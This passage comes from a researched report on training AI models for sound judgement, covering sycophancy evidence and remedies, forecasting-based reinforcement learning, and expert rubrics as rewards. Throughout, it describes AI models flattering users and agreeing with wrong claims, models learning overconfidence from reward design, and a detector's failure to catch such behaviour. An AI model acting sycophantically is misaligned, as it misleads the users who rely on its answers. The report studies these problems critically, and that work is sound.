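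The trial had the same bias it should have caught, because a model rewarded for pleasing users will look better when users are asked whether they are pleased. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delay, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Its account is candid but gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the feedback buttons.

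### How recent models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models. The newest were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. This range is encouraging because it means that training a chatbot does not inevitably make it sycophantic on this test.

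The models were sycophantic more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14.0%). Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made no significant difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. The users were fictional and the messages were written to elicit sycophancy, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

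Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for the 2.5 generation and 1.48 for the 3.0 generation, where lower is better. Both changes were small, and the 3.0 models scored about the same as the 2.0 models. Anthropic, in contrast, describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a term usually used for people who dampen others' enthusiasm.

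That caveat exposes a weakness in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure, which counts unwarranted agreement but not unwarranted objections. None of their messages makes a claim they had marked as simply valid. A model that contradicted everybody would score a perfect 0%, so the lowest rates don't prove good judgement.

### Remedies

Giving raters the evidence is the most obvious remedy, and the repeat of the reading experiment offers some support for it. When the critics reran their improved version without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain to 72% came from access to the text. But the improved version gave the passage to both the model and the reward model, so it is unclear how much the better-informed reward contributed. The experiment's questions also had answers that any careful reader could find in the passage. Raters with every document on COVID-19's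 origin could catch the error about the 92 hospital cases, but they might still disagree about how much the market cluster proves.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of appearing correct, the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding apparent correctness makes wrong answers more misleading, but training this way requires knowing the correct answers.

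A remedy that takes less effort is to prompt the reward model to favor truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation they scored, in which the user requested truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Choosing replies with this altered reward model produced less sycophancy than choosing them with the original. In one test, they had a model instructed to be sycophantic generate 4,096 replies to each misconception, then used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, because most sets of replies included a truthful one.

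Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data before training and rebalancing it so that the examples favoring agreement aren't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. That seems sensible, but they didn't train a model to test it. They also suggest withholding a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction, which their results support more directly because the profile alone caused the 7-point increase.

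### Written principles

Developers can also write down the principles they want replies to follow and have an AI judge score replies against them, but the principles need careful wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values that they suspected might favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

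They then trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, some with these rubrics and others with rubrics for the opposite values. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the attractive value agreed inappropriately more often. The average rate was 39.9% for the attractive values and 36.9% for their opposites, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to almost 3 at the end. The researchers had picked the values to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

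The results also suggest that rubrics are a weak remedy. A few sentences instructing a judge to reward the opposites of agreeable values lowered the 38% rate by only about one percentage point. A rubric aimed directly at sycophancy, or longer training, might do better.

Two of the leading companies publish principles for their models, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Anthropic tests its models for adherence to the constitution and reports that Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and the experts who tried the model knew the document thoroughly. The update was released anyway because no test required for launch measured compliance with that part of the spec. OpenAI concluded that stating goals isn't enough without strong evaluations. A principle influences a model only if it affects the reward,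 and even then it doesn't protect users unless someone can stop a release that violates it.

### Who chooses the reward?

Goldhaber fears that AI companies may distort answers more deliberately, because they have an incentive to use RLHF to remove any concerns their models express about AI development. A model trained this way would be least useful as an adviser on the decisions where he most wants its advice. Even without that intent, ordinary preference training will reduce such warnings if the company's raters or customers find them tiresome. Governments could apply similar pressure as customers. An official might reasonably demand neutral answers, but somebody would have to decide whether neutrality on the origin of COVID-19 means treating both explanations as equally likely or reporting that most virologists favour one.

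This kind of distortion would be harder to notice than flattery. Users' feedback helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within two days of completing the release, but users can't see a warning that a model no longer gives. Tests for sycophancy would probably miss it too, because they look for answers that change with the user, and the model would leave out the warning for everyone.

Outsiders could instead compare the model's answers across subjects. They might ask whether a drug company should pause work after finding a dangerous side effect it can't explain, and whether an AI company should pause after finding dangerous behaviour it can't explain. If the model applied a much stricter standard to the drug company, the model's developer would need to explain why. There may be good reasons for the difference, so the comparison could raise suspicion of bias but not prove it.

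Examining a model's internal activity is a less promising way to catch the problem, at least on the evidence of Wen and colleagues. They tried a detection method that had identified deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained models. Although those models came from the flawed training setup, the failure is still a reason not to rely on detectors tested only on planted examples.

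The developer's own staff can best detect a distorted reward. They can read the rubrics, see how much weight each reward carries, and compare versions of the model before and after a change. But they work for the organisation whose incentives are in question. Independent auditors would need the same access, especially to earlier versions, because they can't tell from a single finished model which of its opinions came from the evidence and which from the reward.

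### The costs of resisting pressure

A company that removes flattery may lose users to one that doesn't. The people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it enough to persuade OpenAI to release it, though liking it briefly doesn't mean they would have kept using it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite research by Ibrahim and others showing that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than their wishes. People do stay with honest doctors, but they may have less patience with an honest chatbot when they can easily switch to a more agreeable one.

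Simply penalising models for changing their answers also makes them less accurate, because some objections are good evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the user is an expert who objects to 90% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. An objection from this user has a Bayes factor of 9 against the answer, so the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the model's confidence should fall to 31%. If the user instead asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question has a Bayes factor of 1 and the model's confidence should stay at 80%.

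Sharma and colleagues challenged the models whether or not their answers were right, so the challenge carried no information about whether an answer was correct. A model in conversation can't know that, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable, though apologising for a correct answer is not. Counting changed answers is also unreliable because models vary from one attempt to the next. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, deals with this by pairing each challenge with a control conversation that differs only in the user's message.

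A better reward would depend on what the objection contains. A model that cites the 92 hospital cases as evidence of an early outbreak should hold its position if the user just repeats "I don't think that's right" with growing irritation, but back down if the user points out that researchers rejected all 92. Developers could write many such pairs of objections and reward the model only when it handles both correctly, so that always giving in or always refusing would earn no reward. Writing the pairs would require people who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

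## Can forecasts of real events supply the missing feedback?

If an event later settles a question, nobody has to judge the arguments about it. Someone forecasting in July whether a government will fall by December does much of what the COVID-19 debaters did. The forecaster picks out the evidence that matters, discounts sources with a reason to mislead, and estimates a probability. In December the forecaster learns whether the government fell, and that outcome doesn't depend on how well the forecast was written or whom it pleased.

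In 2024, Forethought recommended having AI systems write forecasting questions and look up the answers automatically, because this would turn computing power into training data without relying on human knowledge. The main worry was that models weren't yet good enough to make this easy, but researchers had it working the following year.

### Turning news into training questions

Waiting for each event to happen would make training very slow, so developers use events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training text. If that text ends in early 2025, for example, the model still has to predict the result of an election held in June 2025.

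In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write three questions from each of 248,321 news articles. One question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. It comes with a background note, a rule for settling the answer, and the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one from each article, and rewrote wording that gave the answer away. Of the 744,963 questions, 52,183 (7%) passed all the filters.

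The model in training receives a question and up to five passages from news published at least a month before the question's resolution date. It gives an answer and a probability. Another model then checks whether the answer matches the real one, and the resulting score becomes the reward.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look up the outcomes in later news without seeing the forecasts. This is a safer job for an AI system than judging arguments, because the later news gives it information that the forecaster couldn't have had. A judge of arguments has the same evidence as the model it is grading and may share its mistakes.

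Chandak and colleagues also tested the RLCR reward, which gives very little for an answer that is unlikely to be right, even if the model states its confidence honestly. This led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. The researchers then added an extra point for a right answer, which raises the average reward for an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right from 0.01 to 0.11. Stating its confidence honestly still earns the model the highest average reward. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy improved and the Brier score got no worse.

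The group scoring used in RLVR causes a different problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0, so the 100% forecast wins by 0.01. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.81 and 1, so the 90% forecast wins by 0.19. On average the honest forecast is ahead by

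0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01.

But after the division, the winner always gets +1 and the loser −1. The 100% forecast wins nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, which teaches the model to be certain.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, observed this effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, which they then penalised. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed the effect in a larger model. The division made its probabilities worse but barely changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

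### What the training experiments found

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. *Future-as-Label* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news and tested it on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. Their model searched for its own evidence and forecast most events on several dates, so the researchers could grade several forecasts against one outcome.

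The table gives Brier scores. The last column shows the score for giving every outcome the same probability.

| Experiment | Before training | After training | Comparison model | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.25 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | 0.25 |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.771 |

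Each row uses different questions, so the scores aren't comparable across rows. Ye and colleagues' scores are higher partly because many of their questions have more than two outcomes, and they add up the squared errors for every outcome.

Training helped in all three experiments. The improvement is clearest in the second, where the original model did barely better than saying 50% every time. The first result is less decisive than it looks, because the 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts, and a version trained with a different update rule scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, far better than every model. Both Turtel papers have lead authors who work for Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the software that generated many of the questions, so the independent result from Ye and colleagues is valuable.

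Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size, on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Some larger models, however, picked the right answer more often.

Claims that a model forecasts better than leading models need checking against the score for always answering 50%, which is 0.25 (lower is better). Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and reported in *Do Your Own Research* that it beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 0.254 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, so both did slightly worse than always answering 50%. The questions were hard, because the researchers had excluded any that the market considered nearly settled, but market prices still scored 0.189. The model improved more convincingly in calibration error, which fell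 from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions on which it gave a forecast, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

### Finding evidence and weighing it

A forecast can be poor because the forecaster missed something or because they misjudged what they found. Ye and colleagues proved that, under a proper scoring rule, a forecast's average shortfall is exactly the sum of these two errors. The first is the gap between the best possible forecast from everything published by the forecast date and the best possible forecast from what the model read. The second is the gap between the best possible forecast from what the model read and the forecast it reported.

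To see which part had improved, they saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had collected before and after training and gave them to several models that couldn't search. Articles collected after training improved every reader's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Using the trained model as the reader helped more, improving the score by 0.060 (from 0.702 to 0.642) on the articles from before training.

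So training mostly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities, the skill on which the COVID-19 debaters differed most. But the trained model was also better by 0.035 when neither model saw any articles, so more than half of the 0.060 improvement may come from habits unrelated to evidence, such as avoiding extreme probabilities. The remaining 0.025 is a rough estimate of how much better the model became at weighing what it read.

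A result from Mantic, a British forecasting startup, fits with this. Afifi and colleagues report that training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions raised its score on a Metaculus scale by 7 points when the prompts included research on the question, but by only 3 when they didn't. Training apparently both corrected the model's general habits and helped it use evidence.

### How the best systems compare with people

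Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One study found that, 300 days ahead, they could tell which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

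For Cassi's system, the best of them, the p-value was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human forecasts from a fixed point in the past. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection is sound, and the institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

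The test has two kinds of question. Dataset questions concern figures such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data quickly. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecast on these, but forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), an online critic, tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done better than the price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that none had, including the superforecasters. Afifi and colleagues similarly found that models that could see the price ended up close to it. Matching superforecasters on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of judgement than it sounds, because a forecaster can do well by copying the price.

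In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still led, and projected that AI systems would pass its wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the competition by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, described such results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He also thought AI systems were now close to human performance, which he had doubted a year earlier.

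Most of this success probably didn't come from the training methods described above. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic says the most successful approach in tournaments has been to combine an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers relevant information. As far as Mantic knows, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so most of the ability seems to come from the underlying model.

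Ye and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tried both approaches on the same model. A scaffold that has the model keep a record of its beliefs improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.671 (lower is better) without any training. Their training improved it to 0.626. The scaffold alone therefore produced a bit more than half as much improvement as training did.

These results count against a broad version of Wei Dai's argument. Forecasting depends heavily on judgement, and general models have become good at it, apparently without much dedicated feedback. But companies don't publish everything they train on, so they may have trained these models on forecasting questions. Most of these questions also resolve within months, while Dai was worried about strategy over much longer periods.

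### What can go wrong

Leaked answers are the most damaging fault in the data. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' second model selected contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

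Other leaks are harder to see. Websites update old articles, and search engines rank pages using what happened later. Developers may not know when a model's knowledge ends. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* notes that the cutoff reported for Qwen3.8 comes from the model's own output and that the model's publisher hasn't verified it.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone collects settled questions in June, including whether a minister will resign by the end of the year. The answer must be yes, since a "no" couldn't be confirmed until the year ended. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

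*FutureWorld* (2026) offers a more thorough solution by training a model on live questions whose answers don't exist yet. The model does its own searches and is rewarded based on real outcomes. The drawback is that the developers have to wait for the events.

A forecast can score well even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Afifi and colleagues published a transcript in which their trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter against leaks blocked several pages, so the model relied instead on Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and an article about the 2024 election. It reasoned about how he might act if he won, overlooking that he was already president. It put the chance of a meeting at 20%, and no meeting took place. In training, this forecast would have earned 0.96 out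 of a possible 1.

Such errors average out only over many questions. Suppose events of a certain type happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The overconfident forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 whenever the event happens, which is most of the time, and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The calibrated forecaster is therefore ahead by only 0.01 per question on average, and it would take about 380 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Afifi and colleagues' lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 questions, is far too small to show a difference in forecasting ability.

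Chandak and colleagues prefer open-ended questions partly for this reason, since a lucky guess will rarely name the next prime minister of Ukraine.

The questions that are easiest to settle are often not worth asking. For example, one question on Polymarket was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions to favour answers of one to three words and remove numerical ones. They left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A model could become excellent at such short-answer questions without learning to explain why a policy is likely to fail, which is what a minister would want from an adviser.

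Important questions also tend to resolve slowly. Forethought expects plenty of training data for forecasts of the next day's news, and enough for forecasts of 1 to 12 months to learn which types of reasoning work. Beyond a year, developers would have to rely on human feedback. Existing tests have the same limitation. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions that had resolved were mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event helped most with distant events, though these were only weeks away. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for events more than 14 days away and by 0.017 for those within three days.

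Forethought suggests getting round this by training a model only on text that is at least 3, 30 or even 300 years old. Researchers could then ask it for forecasts decades ahead and score them immediately. But dating old text reliably has proved surprisingly difficult, and there is too little text from centuries ago to train a capable model. Developers would have to add text generated by models that know about the present, and that text might reveal later events.

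### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Skill at one type of forecast doesn't reliably carry over to another. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve Chandak and colleagues' model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of those to the training set. When Ye and colleagues applied the same method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one test but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other.

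Policy advice often depends on conditional forecasts, such as how much the risk of a laboratory accident would fall if governments tightened safety rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show how much the rules themselves would reduce the risk, because governments that tighten them may differ in other ways from those that don't.

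Chandak and colleagues' training improved calibration on tests of general facts and science, subjects it hadn't covered. It also made the model's predictions about events up to 2028 more consistent with each other, though not necessarily accurate. Consistency improved by 44% on a measure based on the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between the predictions.

None of these experiments tested whether training on forecasts makes a model better at judging arguments about ethics or the origin of COVID-19. People can use forecasts to test their views in some disputes about the past, but rarely in disputes about ethics. For example, if China were about to release the missing genetic sequences from early patients, supporters of the market and laboratory explanations could each predict what the sequences would show. A model trained on outcomes might be good at making such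 predictions and at updating on the results.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its track record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about how advanced AI could affect society, has proposed a way to address questions that no event will settle. Bentham's Bulldog describes it as arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different epistemic constitution, a set of principles for weighing evidence, intuitions and theories. One system might give more weight to simplicity in a theory and another to a close fit with the data. The systems might also differ in how much they rely on intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they extend lessons from empirical questions to other kinds of question.

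The developers would then see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would ask that system the questions that can't be checked, and trust its answers. They would be hoping that the same ways of reasoning work best on both kinds of question. People already reason in a similar way. Bentham's Bulldog says he knows that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, although nobody can check. A person who believes this is extending a way of thinking that has worked well on things people can observe.

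He also gives two reasons why the plan might fail. First, good reasoning about checkable matters may consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data, and ethics may need something else. Second, the right answers in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which the selection process might not favour. For example, two systems could make identical forecasts and solve the same mathematics problems, though only one starts from the intuition that it is wrong to harm one person to save five. They would get the same score, so the contest would give no reason to prefer either, even though they would give opposite answers to some moral questions.

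Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training that produces superintelligence might also produce generally accurate intuitions. People often go wrong because of biases, such as failing to care about the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and he expects superintelligent systems to lack the standard ones. He adds that if systems with such a good record elsewhere can't be trusted on philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of getting the answers right.

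The first part of this reply works for errors that also cause mistakes on checkable questions. A system that can't grasp the difference between a thousand and a million deaths will make bad forecasts about epidemics, so it would score poorly in the contest. But the intuition about harming one to save five doesn't make forecasts worse, so the contest wouldn't correct it. The second part gives a reason to try the plan if nothing better is available, but not a reason to trust its answers.

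The contest may also fail to identify a single best way of reasoning. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained forecasters with five proper scoring rules. Some of the forecasters had similar overall scores but different combinations of bias, information and noise. If several constitutions tied in the same way, the developers would have no good reason to pick one over the others.

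Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best-performing systems, so that any one system's peculiarities have less effect. Agreement among the systems would be some evidence that a view is true, but weaker evidence if they had all learned the same intuitions from the same human writing.

Researchers could try a modest version of the plan without superintelligence. Forethought proposes instructing AI systems to use different reasoning strategies, checking that they follow them, and seeing which strategies work best on forecasts of up to a year. The results should be lessons that people can understand, such as how far to trust arguments from analogy, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody can explain. People could then ask whether there is any reason to expect a lesson learned from elections and wars to hold in ethics, instead of having to trust all the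 answers produced by the strategy that forecast best.

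## Can expert judgements be collected and used for training?

People who have studied whether it is wrong to harm one person to save five can often tell a careful argument about it from a careless one, even though no future event will settle the question. Developers could collect such judgements and train models on them. Goldhaber favoured this kind of curated feedback, though he had no ready examples. Forethought had suggested in 2024 that models could learn from the feedback of superforecasters, policy analysts and AI strategy researchers. In an essay that won one of the top prizes in AI Impacts' competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy, Gabriel Recchia proposed building datasets for skills such as detecting errors, noticing when small errors accumulate and identifying misleading statements. Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, liked the idea but warned that its success would depend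 on exactly what went into the data, which the original entry had barely specified.

Researchers have since built most of the machinery such a project needs, though mainly for medicine and science.

### From experts to a reward

The first step is to choose questions, such as the origin of COVID-19, on which informed people disagree about the answer but largely agree about what a competent answer has to address. Questions on which experts can't agree what counts as evidence are poor candidates. Developers should also keep some questions out of training to test the model on later.

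The next step is to recruit experts and have them describe good reasoning on each question. *MoReBench* recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had a doctorate, to write criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each criterion covers a single aspect of the reasoning and has a weight, from −3 for critically detrimental to +3 for critically important. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. The final set has 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma.

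The experts have to grade the reasoning and not the conclusion, so the team tested whether the grading criteria achieved this. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, which were not significantly different, while deliberately weaker arguments scored significantly differently from strong ones. Thirty cases are too few to reveal a small bias, but the result is good evidence that a list of criteria can reward quality without favouring either conclusion.

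Developers can then turn the experts' work into a reward in two ways. They can use the criteria as a rubric, which an AI judge applies to each answer. This makes what the experts valued explicit, but somebody has to write a rubric for every question. Or they can train a reward model on the experts' marks. The model can score answers to questions the experts never saw, but because it learns what they valued only indirectly, from the marks, it may reward length or formatting instead.

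Training then works as in RLVR, except that the new score replaces the answer-key check. Afterwards, experts who had no part in the earlier steps should grade the model's answers to the questions that developers kept back. They should grade answers from both before and after training, without knowing which are which. This audit is essential because the training score will usually rise whether or not the reasoning improves.

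### Scoring one answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls get 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose someone asks where COVID-19 came from, and the model replies: "Probably the market. I'd put it at 80%, because about half of the 40 earliest cases had links to it." An expert's rubric might look like this:

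| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why some people consider the market cluster strong evidence and others don't | 1.0 | No |
| States how confident the answer is | 1.0 | Yes |
| Mentions the data that China has not released | 0.7 | No |
| Says what new evidence would change the answer | 0.3 | No |
| Doesn't present the 92 rejected hospital patients as early cases | 0.9 | Yes |

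The weights add up to 3.9 and the answer earns 1.9, so the reward is 1.9 / 3.9 = 0.49. If the model added that a crowded market could also have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere, it would meet the first criterion and earn 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74. An equally thorough answer that gave a laboratory origin a probability of 80% would earn the same reward.

The example also exposes some weaknesses. A blank reply scores 0.9 / 3.9 = 0.23 because it avoids the pitfall. More seriously, no criterion checks whether the evidence justifies 80%. An expert could add one, but would then have to decide how strong the market cluster is as evidence, which the two sides disagree about.

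### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues' main test was HealthBench (Arora, Wei and others, 2025), a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the scores for different kinds of training. In every row but the first, the reward was a single overall mark from an AI judge.

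| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's mark, using a rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Judge's mark, using a rubric written by human experts | 34.8% |
| Judge's mark, using a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

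A good rubric improved the score by 12 percentage points over an unguided judge, but much of that gain came from giving the judge any guidance at all. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer added 8.1. The paper describes even this weakest rubric as significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

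The last two rows matter most for cost because they show that rubrics a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by human experts. Experts might therefore only need to write good answers, which a model could turn into criteria. This shortcut is risky on contestable questions. One of the paper's sample rubrics makes it essential to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate, and another makes it essential to say that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. These criteria grade answers on their conclusions, which is reasonable in medicine and chemistry. But a rubric written the same way from one virologist's answer about COVID-19 would probably make it essential to agree with that virologist.

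HealthBench also favours models trained on rubrics because it marks answers with rubrics itself. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. Models trained with rubrics on other science questions scored 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than models trained with an unguided judge, so the skills carried over to a different format. The equivalent gain on HealthBench was up to 31%.

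A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked worse than criteria written for each question, so developers probably can't use one rubric for good reasoning on every question. Removing all the pitfalls, the rubric items that describe common mistakes, made no difference to the score, which was 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the models which wrote the rubrics were bad at predicting these mistakes. If so, experts could help most by writing the pitfalls, because on contestable questions they often agree about the mistakes even when they disagree about the answer.

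In 2026, the method spread beyond medicine and science. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference on AI in finance, applied it to AI agents. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided grading for its V4 model, and that the model does the grading itself. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, learned from a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidate answers in a tournament. These examples show that developers find rubrics useful at scale, but not how much rubrics improve judgement, since a company changes many things between one model and the next.

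A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining answer-key rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones gave better results than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

### AI judges

Experts can't mark every answer during training. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions and each rubric has 23 criteria, one pass through the questions requires 368,000 decisions. An AI judge can make them cheaply. *MoReBench* compared AI judges on 7,176 decisions that human experts had already made. GPT-5 was the most accurate and cost $156.12, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost as accurate and cost $1.91. At GPT-OSS-120B's price, the 368,000 decisions would cost about $100.

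The AI judges were noticeably less reliable than a second expert would have been. Two experts who marked the same answers had a kappa of 0.75, which means their agreement was 75% of the way from chance to perfect. For example, if chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.75 means they agreed 90% of the time. The researchers scored the AI judges on a different scale, where 100 is perfect agreement with the expert. GPT-5 scored 77 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 76, while a second expert with a kappa of 0.75 would score about 87. This comparison is slightly harsh on the AI judges, because each one's score comes from its worst category of answers. All of them were models from 2025 or earlier.

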